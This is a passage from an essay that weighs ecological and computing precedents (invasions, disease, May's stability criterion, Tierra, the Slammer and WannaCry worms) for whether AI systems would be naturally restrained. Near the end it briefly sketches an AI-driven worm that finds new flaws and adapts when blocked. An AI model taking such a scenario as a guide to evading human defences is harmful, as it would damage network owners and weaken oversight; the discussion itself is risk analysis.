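Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2019), in *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*, concluded that the fungal disease had contributed to the decline of at least 501 species, or 6.5 per cent of known amphibian species. They classed 90 of these as extinct or presumed extinct in the wild, and another 124 had declined by more than 90 per cent. Declines peaked in the 1980s, more than a decade before anyone identified the fungus. Of 292 surviving species with known trends, 60 showed signs of recovery, mostly small increases in single populations.

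The total is less certain than it looks. Lambert and colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce the ratings of how strong the evidence was for each species, and more than half of the ratings changed, many of them dropping to expert opinion alone. For 21 species rated as having stronger evidence, the only reference was a survey of expert opinion. Scheele and colleagues (2020) replied in *Response to Comment on “Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity”*, pointing to the extensive earlier research behind their assessment. Both sides accept that the fungus has done severe damage, but they disagree about which species it affected and how many.

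The saying therefore holds only in a narrow form. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness* (2006), an article on a contagious cancer of Tasmanian devils, reports no known case in which a pathogen with a single host species had wiped out that host. A parasite with a second host may have done so on Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean. People brought black rats there in 1899, and within about a decade both native rat species were gone. Museum specimens of the native rats contain DNA from a blood parasite of black rats, but only in animals caught after the black rats arrived. This is strong circumstantial evidence that the parasite killed them, but nobody can now test whether it did.

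The fungus could live on tolerant frogs and the snake could eat lizards, so neither depended entirely on the victims it was depleting. This removed the feedback that would otherwise have protected those victims.

### Changing the conditions of life

The most far-reaching case, and the hardest to reconstruct, is that of cyanobacteria, microbes that use sunlight to split water and release oxygen as waste. The air contained almost no oxygen for roughly the first half of the earth's history. Sulphur in old rocks has an isotope pattern that forms only without oxygen, and that pattern disappears between about 2.4 and 2.3 billion years ago. Geologists call this rise in oxygen the Great Oxidation Event. Estimates of when cyanobacteria began producing oxygen range from shortly before the event to more than 500 million years earlier. In the meantime, volcanic gases and dissolved iron could have absorbed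 the oxygen they released.

Many accounts call the event the first mass extinction, since oxygen poisons many microbes that evolved without it. The idea is plausible but nearly impossible to check, because microbes of that age left few fossils that could show a species disappearing. Relatives of the old microbes still live in mud, deep rock and animal guts, so the group lost most of the earth's surface but did not die out. Oxygen may also have caused an ice age by destroying methane that kept the planet warm, but the dates are too uncertain to settle this.

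Cyanobacteria are a large group, not one species. No rival or predator seems to have stopped them from adding oxygen to the air, but nutrients did limit them. Malcolm Hodgskiss and colleagues inferred in 2019, from minerals in northern Canada, that life's total productivity fell sharply about 2.05 billion years ago, possibly because phosphorus ran short. The air never became oxygen-free again, which could count as ruin for the microbes but later made animals possible.

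Humans are the second case. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, roughly two thirds of the genera of land mammals heavier than 44 kilograms died out. Africa, where these animals had lived alongside humans and their ancestors the longest, lost about 18 per cent. North America lost about 72 per cent and Australia about 88 per cent.

The timing is the main argument for blaming people. On each continent, losses tended to follow human arrival, and most of the extinct animals had lived through several earlier ice ages. Mammoths survived on Wrangel Island, off Siberia, until about 4,000 years ago, thousands of years after they had died out on the mainland. In New Zealand, where there was no comparable change in climate, the moa died out within a century or two of people arriving in the 13th century.

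Hunters did not need to kill a large share of the animals each year to make a population collapse. Suppose that a mammoth population can grow by 3 per cent a year and hunters take 4 per cent. The population then shrinks by 1 per cent a year, falling from 100,000 to fewer than 100 in about 700 years. No hunter would notice much change in a lifetime. This result depends on hunters taking the same share as mammoths become rare, which is realistic only if the hunters can live on other food, as the snakes on Guam could.

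Global comparisons favour humans as the main cause of the extinctions. Rhys Lemoine and colleagues, for example, found in 2023 that human expansion explained the pattern better than climate did. For particular species, especially in northern Eurasia and North America, the shift from dry grassland to wet tundra and forest may have mattered as much or more. Those who emphasise climate point out that North American losses cluster around the abrupt warming and cooling at the end of the last ice age, and that archaeologists have found few sites where people clearly killed the extinct species. If human footprints in New Mexico are correctly dated to 21,000 to 23,000 years ago, people and mammoths shared the continent for some 10,000 years. Ancient DNA also shows that some populations shrank well before they died out.

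### Hunger and new enemies

Some populations stop growing because they use up what they live on. The US Coast Guard put 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island, in the Bering Sea, in 1944. The reindeer had no wolves to avoid and a thick mat of lichen to eat, and by 1963 there were about 6,000 of them. By then they had eaten most of the lichen, which grows back very slowly, and after one hard winter only about 40 reindeer were left. They later died out. The logistic equation describes this case poorly, because the herd grew far beyond the number the island could support and also lowered that number.

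An invasive species can also accumulate new enemies. In the Hudson River, native blue crabs learned to eat invasive zebra mussels, and the mussels' yearly death rate rose from 46 per cent to more than 99 per cent over twenty years. Yet there were as many mussels as before, because enough young ones settled each year to replace the dead. Strayer, D'Antonio and colleagues (2017), in *Boom-bust dynamics in biological invasions*, use this case to show that a stronger enemy does not always reduce a population. They also describe how quagga mussels, a later invader, displaced zebra mussels in many places in the North American Great Lakes, which ended up with more invasive mussels than before.

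Disease can act faster than predators. According to *Precipitous Declines in Northern Gulf of Mexico Invasive Lionfish Populations*, numbers of invasive lionfish in the northern Gulf fell steeply after a skin disease appeared. The paper also reports that the proportion of young fish had returned to about its 2014 level by autumn 2018, so the decline may be temporary.

### Rabbits and myxoma virus

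Australia's rabbits have had the longest documented struggle with a new disease. A landowner in Victoria released about two dozen European rabbits in 1859, and by the late 1940s there were several hundred million. In 1950 government scientists released myxoma virus, which causes only mild illness in its natural South American host but killed more than 99 per cent of the European rabbits it infected. Mosquitoes spread it, and rabbit densities fell by more than 90 per cent.

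The virus soon evolved to be less deadly. Mosquitoes pick it up from sores on a sick rabbit, so a strain that kills quickly has little time to spread. For example, if mosquitoes carry the virus from each sick rabbit to one other every two days, a rabbit that is infectious for five days before it dies infects 2.5 others on average, and one that lasts fifteen days infects 7.5. Very mild strains also spread poorly, because rabbits cleared them and carried less virus in their skin. Within a few years the most common strains were between these extremes, and they still killed 70 to 95 per cent of laboratory rabbits.

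The rabbits also became more resistant. Ian Marshall and Frank Fenner caught young wild rabbits at Lake Urana in New South Wales after successive epidemics and infected them with a standard strain. It killed 90 per cent of rabbits whose ancestors had not been exposed to the disease, but only 26 per cent of those whose ancestors had been through seven epidemics.

Rabbit numbers recovered. A second virus spread through the country from 1995 and again cut densities by more than 90 per cent, but the rabbits recovered from that too. Meanwhile the first virus had regained some of its virulence. Peter Kerr and colleagues reported in 2017 that strains from the 1990s killed laboratory rabbits in a new way, by causing their immune systems to collapse. Both diseases still break out, but neither has wiped out the rabbits.

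A host species can evolve resistance to a disease only if enough animals survive, and in some species too few do. *Drivers of the likelihood of evolutionary rescue* (2026) describes earlier models in which a host adapts if the disease kills enough animals to favour resistant ones, but not so many that the population dies out first. Hundreds of millions of fast-breeding rabbits were well placed to adapt this way, unlike a frog species confined to one mountainside.

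The rabbits' case gives little reason to rely on natural enemies that are already present. Foxes, cats, eagles and drought all killed rabbits, but none prevented the plague. The first severe check on their numbers came 91 years after the release, when people deliberately imported a virus from another continent.

### How often do invaders decline unaided?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often invasive populations collapse. Simberloff and Gibbons (2004), in *Now you See them, Now you don't!*, found that large populations of invaders occasionally do, and that researchers have seldom tested why. The giant African snail and Canadian pondweed tend to spread rapidly and then decline rapidly. Disease may explain the snail's collapses, but the pondweed's are unexplained. Several other famous collapses may have been low points in a regular cycle, and some that looked spontaneous were probably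 caused by a competitor that arrived later.

Other ecologists think declines are more common, and some evidence supports them. Most of the major invasive ant species have had local populations crash, and a 2016 study cited by Strayer and colleagues found severe collapses in many introduced bird populations. But Strayer and colleagues also show that a popular measure, which compares a population's highest count with the lowest one after it, greatly exaggerates how common and severe crashes are. A population that fluctuates between 500 and 1,500 for thirty years without any trend can seem to have crashed by two thirds. In a Dutch survey that Strayer and colleagues mention, most people believed that nature tends to return to its original state after an invasion, which is a more confident view than the evidence supports.

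Simberloff and Gibbons conclude that a possible collapse is no reason to leave an invader alone, except for the few species that have collapsed repeatedly. They add that even these species may do lasting damage before they collapse. Such damage also counts against the constraint argument's fourth premise, that the limit would leave the host environment intact. Nearly every species described here eventually reached a limit, but most caused losses that have not been reversed.

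| Species | How long the damage took | What has limited it so far | Lasting loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brown tree snake, Guam | About 40 years | Scarcer prey, and trapping in small areas | The Guam flycatcher, and forest birds across most of the island |
| Nile perch, Lake Victoria | About 10 years, after 20 years of being rare | Heavy fishing, from about 35 years after its arrival | Many cichlid species, though some have returned |
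| Chytrid fungus | Under 18 months on Dominica, decades worldwide | Resistance in a few species, after decades | Probably dozens of amphibian species |
| Reindeer, St Matthew Island | 19 years | Starvation, in the twentieth year | Lichen, still sparse decades later |
| Rabbits, Australia | About 50 years to cover most of their range | Two imported viruses, after 91 and 136 years | Native plants and, with foxes and cats, several mammals |
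| Cyanobacteria | Possibly hundreds of millions of years | Shortage of nutrients | An oxygen-free surface, gone for over 2 billion years |
| Humans and large mammals | A century or two in New Zealand, thousands of years on some continents | No lasting limit yet | With climate, about two thirds of large mammal genera |

The table lists famous disasters, so it can't show how often invasions end this way. It does show that a species can reach its limit too late to prevent serious damage. The reindeer reached theirs within twenty years, which is quick compared with the other cases, but the lichen was already gone by then.

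## Does a richer web of species make an ecosystem more stable?

Before the 1970s, most ecologists shared Charles Elton's belief that communities with many species are more stable than simple ones. A common argument was that a predator can survive the loss of one kind of prey if it has others to eat. Anyone who expects many different AI systems to be safer than a few makes a similar assumption. In 1972, Robert May, a physicist turned ecologist, challenged Elton's view by showing that adding species, or links between them, can make a randomly assembled community less stable.

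### May's criterion

May considered a community at equilibrium, with every population constant, and asked what would happen after a small disturbance. The community is locally stable if it tends to return to the equilibrium.

Two species are enough to show what can go wrong. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are the amounts by which two populations exceed their equilibrium sizes, with negative values for a shortfall. As long as both are small, they change at roughly these rates:

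dx₁/dt = −d·x₁ + m·x₂

dx₂/dt = −d·x₂ + n·x₁

The number d is the strength of self-regulation, a population's tendency to return to its equilibrium while its neighbours stay constant. Crowding is a typical cause, and Jacquet (2016) treats d as the strength of competition within a species. The number m is the effect of species 2 on species 1, and n is the effect of species 1 on species 2. Suppose d is 1.

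- If m and n are both 0.5, the species are mutualists. With ten extra individuals of each, both populations change at a rate of −10 + 5 = −5, so the disturbance dies away.
- If m and n are both 1.5, the same ten extra individuals of each make both populations change at −10 + 15 = 5, and the disturbance grows.
- If m and n are both −1.5, the species are competitors. Ten too many of one and ten too few of the other widen the gap, which is why the two competitors with a and b at 1.5, in the earlier example, could not coexist.
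- If m is 1.5 and n is −1.5, species 1 is a predator and species 2 its prey. Extra prey lead to extra predators, which reduce the prey again. The two may overshoot, but they return to equilibrium however strong the links between them are.

For S species, these numbers form a table with S rows and S columns, called the community matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the effect of species j on species i, and the entries on the diagonal are all −d. A community of 100 species has 10,000 entries, far more than anyone could measure, so May drew the effects between species at random. Each possible link exists with probability C, and the strengths of the links have an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, which is their typical size. When S is large, such a community is almost certainly stable if

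σ√(SC) < d

and almost certainly unstable if σ√(SC) is greater than d.

The square root arises because helpful and harmful effects partly cancel. Each species is affected by about SC others, and the total of many random effects grows with the square root of their number. Self-regulation has to outweigh that total. The exact argument uses the matrix's eigenvalues, numbers that give the rates at which different patterns of disturbance grow or shrink. The ecosystem is stable only if every eigenvalue has a negative real part. In a large random matrix, the eigenvalues fill a disc centred at −d with radius σ√(SC), so their real parts are all negative only if σ√(SC) is less than d.

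With d at 1 and C at 0.1, a community of 100 species is stable only if the interaction strength, σ, is below about 0.32. With 400 species, that limit halves to about 0.16. If σ stayed at 0.2 while the community grew, the community would become unstable at about 250 species. In large systems the shift from stable to unstable is abrupt, so slightly stronger links may be enough to destabilize a community close to the threshold.

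Nothing in this derivation depends on biology. Allesina and Tang point out in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (2012) that such criteria hold for any system of differential equations at equilibrium. Researchers have since applied similar reasoning to banks.

The result has a narrow scope. An unstable community moves away from its equilibrium, but it may then settle after losing a few species, or fluctuate for centuries without losing any. Allesina and Tang acknowledge that ecologists believe natural systems operate far from a steady state. No one thinks that species interact at random, either. *Fluctuation spectra of large random dynamical systems reveal hidden structure* (Krumbeck, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports that some critics accept random matrices only as a baseline for comparison with real ecosystems.

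### How large food webs can exist

Rainforests and coral reefs contain thousands of species, so their interactions must be weak on average or differ from random ones in some stabilising way. May suggested that links might form modules. In one of his examples, communities of 12 species with 15 per cent of the possible links are almost never stable. When the same number of links is confined to three separate groups of four species, a disturbance in one group cannot spread to the others, and 35 per cent of the communities are stable.

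Allesina and Tang examined the types of interaction. In May's random matrices, predator-prey pairs are twice as common as mutualist pairs, and the rest are competitors or affect each other in only one direction. Allesina and Tang built communities with one type at a time and recorded the largest number of species that still had at least an even chance of stability. These are their results with C at 0.1, σ at 0.5 and d at 1:

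| Type of community | Largest number of species |
| --- | --- |
| Predators and prey, linked at random | 314 |
| Predators and prey, in more realistic food webs | 149 or 298, depending on the model |
| All types of interaction at random | 50 |
| Competition only | 17 |
| Competition and mutualism | 17 |
| Mutualism only | 16 |
| Mutualism in which specialists share partners with generalists | 9 |

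The two-species example explains most of this ranking. Predators and prey correct each other's excesses, while pairs of mutualists or competitors can amplify them. For communities in which helpful and harmful effects balance on average, *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023) gives a general form of the criterion:

σ√(SC)(1 + ρ) < d

Here ρ is the correlation between the effects that the two species in a pair have on each other. In Allesina and Tang's examples, it is about −0.64 for predators and prey, zero for random links, and 0.64 for the mixture of competition and mutualism. As ρ approaches −1, so that every benefit to a predator comes with an equal loss to its prey, the maximum size of a stable web grows without limit.

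Many ecologists have also credited weak links with keeping food webs stable. Weakening every link does make a web more stable, because it lowers σ. But Allesina and Tang compared communities with the same σ, some with many weak links and a few strong ones, others with more links of middling strength. Among predators and prey, the communities with many weak links were less stable. With the values in the table, replacing a bell-shaped distribution of strengths with a uniform one, which has fewer weak links, raises the theoretical limit from about 300 species to about 640. Among mutualists and competitors, having many weak links makes communities more stable.

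Realistic food-web structure also reduced stability, as the table shows. Yet real food webs have both this structure and many weak links, and they last. Allesina and Tang suggest that the two features together may increase stability, even though each alone reduces it. For example, a predator with many kinds of prey may affect each kind only slightly. Jacquet's analysis of 116 food webs fits this suggestion. More complex webs did not tend to be less stable, which Jacquet attributes to many weak links together with a correlation between predators' effects on prey and prey's effects on predators.

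Stability also depends on species limiting their own growth. György Barabás and colleagues showed in 2017 that food webs with realistic structure cannot be stable unless most of their species regulate themselves fairly strongly, so interactions between predators and prey are not enough on their own.

### Cooperation and competition among microbes

In *The ecology of the microbiome* (2015), Katharine Coyte and colleagues found that mutualism also makes microbial communities less stable in models of the human gut. Microbes that feed on one another's waste can be very productive together, but when one becomes more common, its partners do too, which helps the first one further. Declines reinforce one another in the same way. Competition between microbes damps these feedbacks, so it can benefit the person they live in.

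Surveys of microbes suggest that cooperation is uncommon. *Transitioning from Microbiome Composition to Microbial Community Interactions* reports estimates that at least 86 per cent of interactions between strains or species are competitive, and *Metabolic ecology of microbiomes* describes cooperation as relatively rare in the human microbiome. Coyte and colleagues describe ways in which the host stabilizes the gut community. The immune system suppresses microbes, the gut keeps some of them apart, and the host feeds some of them directly. Because the gut community's stability depends partly on the host, people who hope for mutualism between humans and AI systems cannot assume that mutual dependence would bring stability by itself.

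Hu and colleagues tested the theory on bacteria before their invasion experiments. According to MIT News' *What drives ecosystems to instability?*, they assembled communities of 2 to 48 species and strengthened the interactions by adding food. With few species and weak interactions, every species survived at steady numbers. When either increased, some species died out while the others remained steady. When either increased further, the populations kept fluctuating.

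In the theory Hu and colleagues tested, only the strength of interactions matters, not whether they are competitive, cooperative or predatory, but Allesina and Tang's results conflict with that. The experiment cannot settle the disagreement because most of the interactions between its bacteria were competitive. It supports May's general prediction that more species and stronger links lead to instability, but it did not test how predators and prey affect the threshold for instability.

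The fluctuating communities did not collapse, and they tended to keep a larger share of their species than the steady ones. In the later invasion experiments, 8 of 17 communities kept fluctuating, and these contained about twice as many species as the other nine. But the researchers added small numbers of all the original species every day, to imitate arrivals from nearby habitats. These additions may have rescued species that would otherwise have died out when their numbers were low, and a closed community would not receive them.

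### Four meanings of stability

Ecologists use the word "stability" in so many ways that Volker Grimm and Christian Wissel collected 163 definitions in 1997. Four meanings matter most for the constraint argument:

- **Return:** the community goes back to equilibrium after a small disturbance. This is May's local stability.
- **Steadiness of the total:** some overall quantity, such as the weight of all plants in a field, varies little from year to year.
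- **Persistence:** each species remains present.
- **Resistance:** a large shock, such as a drought, causes little change.

A community can be stable in one of these ways but not in another. Krumbeck and colleagues studied model communities of predators and prey that are constantly subject to small random disturbances. When the two species in each pair have equal and opposite effects on each other, these communities always tend to return to equilibrium, even if self-regulation is very weak. But weaker self-regulation leads to larger fluctuations, because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded. Individual species also fluctuated in very different ways, so the community's average behaviour was a poor guide to any one species.

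A community can also recover its earlier state after small disturbances but not after large ones. Lopes, Amor and Gore (2024), in *Cooperative growth in microbial communities is a driver of multistability*, grew six microbial species relevant to the human respiratory tract. Under the same conditions, the community could settle into any of four stable states, each with a different dominant species. A big enough disturbance could in principle move such a community permanently from one state to another. Lopes and colleagues attribute the multiple stable states partly to cooperation within species, since some of the microbes grew better when there were more of them.

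The best-known evidence on steadiness comes from Cedar Creek, a research area in Minnesota. *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability in a decade-long grassland experiment* (Tilman, Reich and Knops, 2006) reports on 168 plots there, each nine metres square and sown with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 species. The researchers chose the species at random from a list of 18, mostly prairie grasses and herbs, and weeded out any others. Every August from 1996 to 2005 they cut, dried and weighed strips of vegetation. Growing-season rainfall varied more than twofold over those years.

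The researchers measured steadiness by dividing a plot's average plant weight by its standard deviation over time. After they removed long-term trends, the plots with 16 species were about 70 per cent steadier than those with one, although individual species were less steady in the more diverse plots. Total plant weight was steadier in the second five years than in the first, and the benefit of diversity was greater. This gives some support to the idea that communities become more stable with age, though the plots were only about twelve years old at the end.

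Averaging explains much of the difference in stability between the total weight and the weight of each species. Tilman and colleagues found that the variance of a species' weight rose in proportion to its average weight to the power 1.6. Suppose one species in an invented plot weighs 100 units on average, with a standard deviation of 50. If four species instead average 25 units each, the formula gives each a standard deviation of about 16.5. If their good and bad years are independent, the standard deviation of the total is about 33.

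| | One species | Four species |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average total weight | 100 | 100 |
| Steadiness of each species | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Steadiness of the total | 2.0 | 3.0 |

In the real experiment, diverse plots also produced more. In its last five years, plots with 16 species averaged 180 per cent more plant matter than plots with one, and a higher average counts as greater steadiness if the fluctuations grow proportionally less. But Tilman and colleagues found no sign that species in diverse plots made up for one another's bad years more than species in less diverse plots did. The total was steadier mainly because of averaging and higher growth, so its steadiness is not evidence that the species held one another in check.

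Diversity also did not protect plants from every shock. Andrea Pfisterer and Bernhard Schmid imposed an eight-week drought on another grassland experiment and reported in 2002 that plots with many species lost the same proportion of their plant matter as plots with few species. The diverse plots lost more in total because they had more to begin with. Tilman and colleagues think the effects of diversity vary over short periods and become consistently positive over longer ones.

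The constraint argument's fourth premise is about what happens to particular things, including people, so a steady total cannot support it. An economy's total output, for example, could hold steady while people's share of it shrank every year. The host environment stays intact only if people and the things they depend on persist, and the Cedar Creek results give no reason to expect that a diverse system protects any one of its members.

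### Stability without reproduction

Natural selection explains why beavers build dams, because beavers with good dams leave more offspring, but it does not explain a stable forest in the same way, since forests do not have offspring that inherit their food webs. Stability is hardest to explain by natural selection for the earth as a whole. The Gaia hypothesis, which James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis developed in the 1970s, holds that life and its surroundings together keep the planet habitable. But as Boyle (2025) explains, natural selection acts on organisms that compete locally, whereas the climate changes across the whole planet and over very long periods.

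Ordinary selection can still produce some local stability. *Selection for Gaia across multiple scales* (Lenton, Daines and colleagues, 2018) describes computer models in which microbes evolve to feed on one another's waste. Once each microbe's waste is food for another, nutrients circulate and all the microbes in the loop grow faster. If separate communities affect only their own surroundings, those that improve their surroundings become denser and spread into their neighbours' territory. This selection between communities cannot work for a well-mixed atmosphere, because every community shares the benefits and the damage.

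A system can also become stable because unstable arrangements do not last. In the late 1940s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine from four surplus wartime bomb-navigation devices. Whenever one of its main variables went outside a set range, the machine rewired itself at random until it found an arrangement that stayed within range. Lenton and colleagues call the equivalent process in nature sequential selection. A community that damages its surroundings loses species and reorganizes, perhaps several times, and stops at the first arrangement that lasts, whether or not it is a good one.

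In a model called Greenhouse World, organisms alter a shared atmosphere, which changes the temperature, and new species appear from time to time. A randomly assembled community usually loses one or more species before it settles into a simpler, stable form. Later a newcomer upsets it, and the process repeats. The community typically stabilizes between 10 and 30 times before everything dies out, which can happen when an invader sets off a chain of extinctions and worsening conditions. In another model, collapses become rarer with time because large established populations leave fewer resources for newcomers.

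W. Ford Doolittle, a molecular biologist and once a prominent critic of the Gaia hypothesis, proposed an even simpler process in 2014, now known as selection by survival. Suppose people dig 1,000 ponds. Half have a fragile mixture of species with a 50 per cent chance of collapsing each decade, and half have a sturdy mixture with a 5 per cent chance. After fifty years, about 16 fragile ponds and 387 sturdy ones remain. The share of sturdy ponds has risen from 50 to 96 per cent, although no pond has reproduced or improved.

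Critics doubt that this process can explain much. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has argued that without reproduction, selection can only remove things from a shrinking collection. Arthur and Wilkinson defend the Gaia hypothesis in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?* (2026), but they regard the simplest version of selection by survival as almost a tautology, since it claims only that whatever survives has properties that let it survive. They think it becomes a real explanation if the survivors also change. Doolittle argues that a system that lasts longer has more time to acquire more features that help it last. A long-lived pond, for example, might gain a plant that limits algae. No one knows whether this has contributed much to the earth's stability.

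The ponds also show that studying only survivors can be misleading. An ecologist who arrived after fifty years would find nearly all the ponds sturdy, and might wrongly conclude that ponds in general are naturally stable. Ehrlich and Birch made a similar point about the species that exist today.

We can't avoid this bias when we study the earth, because people could only have evolved on a planet that stayed habitable for billions of years. Even if 999 out of 1,000 planets with life soon became uninhabitable, any observers would still live on the remaining one. The earth's long history of life is therefore weak evidence that living systems usually regulate their surroundings. Lenton and colleagues suggest testing this by looking for life on planets around other stars. If life tends to stabilize planets, inhabited planets should be older on average than they would otherwise be.

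### Newly assembled systems

A newly assembled system still has the unstable arrangements that older systems have lost. In the pond example, about 27 per cent of new ponds collapse in their first decade, but only about 7 per cent of those that have survived fifty years collapse in the next. An estimate for a new pond based on the record of old ones would therefore be about a quarter of the actual risk. An estimate of the risk from a new population of AI systems would be too low for the same reason if it relied on the record of old forests.

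New systems also tend to have more unused resources. In some of the models that Lenton and colleagues describe, "rebel" organisms appear that can use a resource no other organism has exploited. They multiply quickly and change the surroundings, and other populations crash. Most of these communities recover in a new form, but a few die out. Lenton and colleagues compare these rebels to humans gaining access to fossil fuels. Older communities are less vulnerable because they have already used most of what a rebel could exploit.

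Engineers can choose how to arrange a system, while ecosystems are left with the arrangements that survive. Engineers could keep groups of AI systems separate, as in May's modules, or build in limits on each system's growth. But under May's criterion, a safe design could later become unsafe. If people add more systems, connect more of them and let them affect one another more strongly, σ√(SC) rises, and d doesn't necessarily rise with it.

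People can also accept losing some ponds to find out which ones last, but there is only one human society. If it had to find a stable arrangement with AI systems by trial and error, people would have to live through the failures, and the arrangement that finally lasted might not include everything they wanted to keep. Similarly, by the time a community in Greenhouse World settles down, some of its species have died out.

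## What have computer networks and financial markets shown?

Computer networks and financial markets offer a test of the constraint argument's third premise, that AI systems would face restraints similar to those on species, and that these would be strong and fast enough. Both have held populations of competing programs or strategies for decades. Rivals, enemies and resistance appeared, sometimes without anyone planning them, but many of these restraints acted too late to prevent damage, and people did much of the restraining.

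### Parasites in a closed computer

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes a sealed world in which programs evolved their own enemies. Thomas Ray, an ecologist, built a simulated computer called Tierra, with room for 60,000 instructions, and put into it a single 80-instruction program that could only copy itself. Programs took turns on the processor, which represented energy, and occupied memory, which represented space. When the memory was about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, mostly the oldest and those that made the most errors. Copying was slightly unreliable, so offspring sometimes differed from their parents. A program could write only in its own memory, but it could read and run its neighbours' code.

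About 375 copies soon filled the memory. The following then evolved, although Ray had designed none of it:

1. A single changed bit made some programs misjudge where they ended, so they produced offspring of only 45 instructions. The offspring lacked the code for copying, but they could run a neighbour's copying code instead. They were parasites.
2. Some programs of 79 instructions resisted these parasites, which died out among them. Later a parasite of 51 instructions got past the resistance.
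3. Hyperparasites appeared. When a parasite ran a hyperparasite's copying code, it lost control of its own processor, which from then on made copies of the hyperparasite.
4. The hyperparasites wiped out the parasites and filled the memory with close relatives. Some of these shrank to 61 instructions and could copy themselves only next to similar programs. Cheats of 27 instructions then settled between them and took over their processors.

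Ray compared this kind of theft to a neighbour diverting your power lines next door and leaving you with the bill, according to the University of Delaware Messenger.

The parasites' numbers depended on how common their hosts were. When hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying code within reach and could not copy themselves. Their failed attempts produced errors that moved them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recovered. To see whether parasites affected diversity, Ray switched off mutation and started a community with programs of 20 different sizes. After 30 million instructions, 8 sizes were left. When he repeated the run with one type of parasite added, 16 were left, including the parasite. The parasite helped maintain diversity, much as Paine's sea stars did on the rocky shore.

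Tierra is good evidence that enemies can arise among self-copying programs and restrain other programs. It is weaker evidence that this restraint lasts, since the hyperparasites eliminated the parasites and then dominated completely. Some communities also died out. In two of them, programs had grown so long that copying errors probably spoiled nearly all their offspring.

The limits that never failed in Tierra were the ones Ray built in. No program could switch off the reaper, enlarge the memory or move to another computer. Ray used a simulated machine partly because he feared that code evolving on real ones could produce viruses that would be hard to eradicate. Miller and Drexler had argued that the rules of an ecosystem determine what evolves in it, and the programs in Tierra could not change its rules.

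De Wilde and Briscoe studied software agents under a different rule, in which users' requests determine which combinations of agents survive. They call such a population stable if the probability of finding it in each possible state eventually stops changing. This is a fifth meaning of stability, and it is little guide to safety, because a population could meet the definition while spending most of its time in a state that no user wanted.

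### Why has no worm taken over the internet?

Programs that copy themselves have also spread on real computers since the 1980s, which the philosopher Maarten Boudry calls a natural experiment. The fastest early case was Slammer, a worm, which is a program that spreads between computers without anyone opening a file. It appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003 and exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software. At 376 bytes, it fit in a single packet of data. An infected machine sent copies to random internet addresses as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies.

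The number of machines infected by Slammer doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), an early report by David Moore, Vern Paxson and colleagues. Infections by Code Red, a 2001 worm, took 37 minutes to double. Going from one infected machine to 75,000 requires just over 16 doublings, which would take a little over two minutes at Slammer's initial pace and ten hours at Code Red's.

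Slammer couldn't keep up that pace. In *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), the same team showed that its spread at first followed the logistic curve. After about three minutes, infected machines were sending more than 55 million probes a second, and the copies had begun to compete for bandwidth. Within ten minutes Slammer had infected more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines, at least 75,000 in all. It carried no destructive code, but the congestion shut down cash machines, led airlines to cancel flights and disabled data terminals at an emergency call centre near Seattle.

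Within an hour, many network operators were blocking Slammer's traffic. This relieved the congestion but, as Moore and colleagues point out, did not limit the spread, because almost every susceptible machine was already infected. The worm stopped spreading when it ran short of new hosts. Cleaning up was easy. Owners could restart the server, install the patch or close the port the worm used, a security researcher told IT World Canada.

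Microsoft had released that patch six months earlier. A model of epidemics, which tracks how fast an infection finds new hosts, was a better guide to the danger than the existence of a remedy, which could have made the problem seem nearly solved. Paxson and two of his co-authors had used such a model the year before to predict worms too fast for any human response.

Defenders were also lucky that few essential services used Slammer's port. If the worm had spread through the port for ordinary web traffic, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm. Moore and colleagues think that if Slammer had stopped sending probes after ten minutes, people would have needed hours or days to identify the attack and might never have found many of the infected machines.

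No worm has taken over, partly because each one has had a narrow niche. The internet had well over 100 million connected computers in early 2003, and Slammer could infect fewer than one in a thousand of them. Owners can also switch off infected machines and reinstall clean software, which has no equivalent for infected frogs. Criminals usually want their victims' computers to keep working, at least until they have been paid. Other people have also intervened, sometimes stopping a worm by luck. WannaCry, which encrypted files on more than 200,000 computers in May 2017, was written to contact an unregistered web address and shut down if it got a reply. A British researcher registered the address, without at first knowing what would happen, and the worm largely stopped spreading.

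Several of these protections depended on malware being unable to adapt by itself. Ray noted in 1991 that viruses and worms could copy themselves but could not evolve, because almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks it. Some viruses disguise themselves by rewriting their own code, but that does not give them a new way in. Slammer could not get around a closed port, so a human programmer had to find another flaw and write another worm, which took time. Malware's inability to adapt also kept the niche narrow.

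As of 2026, the most capable AI systems can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks with little human help. A worm that used such a system might try a different flaw on each machine and change its network traffic when someone blocked it. It would still need processors and electricity, and owners could unplug the machines it ran on.

The same skills help defenders. In August 2025, in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and repaired 43 of them. But a repair protects users only after maintainers have checked that it breaks nothing else and owners have installed it. Slammer's victims had had six months to install the repair for the flaw it used, and WannaCry's had had two.

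The record of malware therefore only partly supports the third premise. Defences exist and improve, and most outbreaks have ended with the internet intact. But people built those defences, usually after the damage was done, and their task was easier because the malware could not respond.

### Monocultures and keystones

Automatic updates can address slow patching, but they require many machines to trust the same supplier. This shared dependence is a form of monoculture, a system whose parts are so alike that one fault or attack affects most of them.

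Dan Geer and six other security specialists made the best-known case against software monocultures in *CyberInsecurity*, a report published in September 2003. Windows ran on more than 90 per cent of the world's desktop computers, so an attack that worked on one would work on most. The specialists compared this to a field planted with a single crop, and suggested that no operating system should run more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry. The report's publisher was a trade association that included rivals of Microsoft. Geer lost his job at a security firm whose clients included Microsoft.

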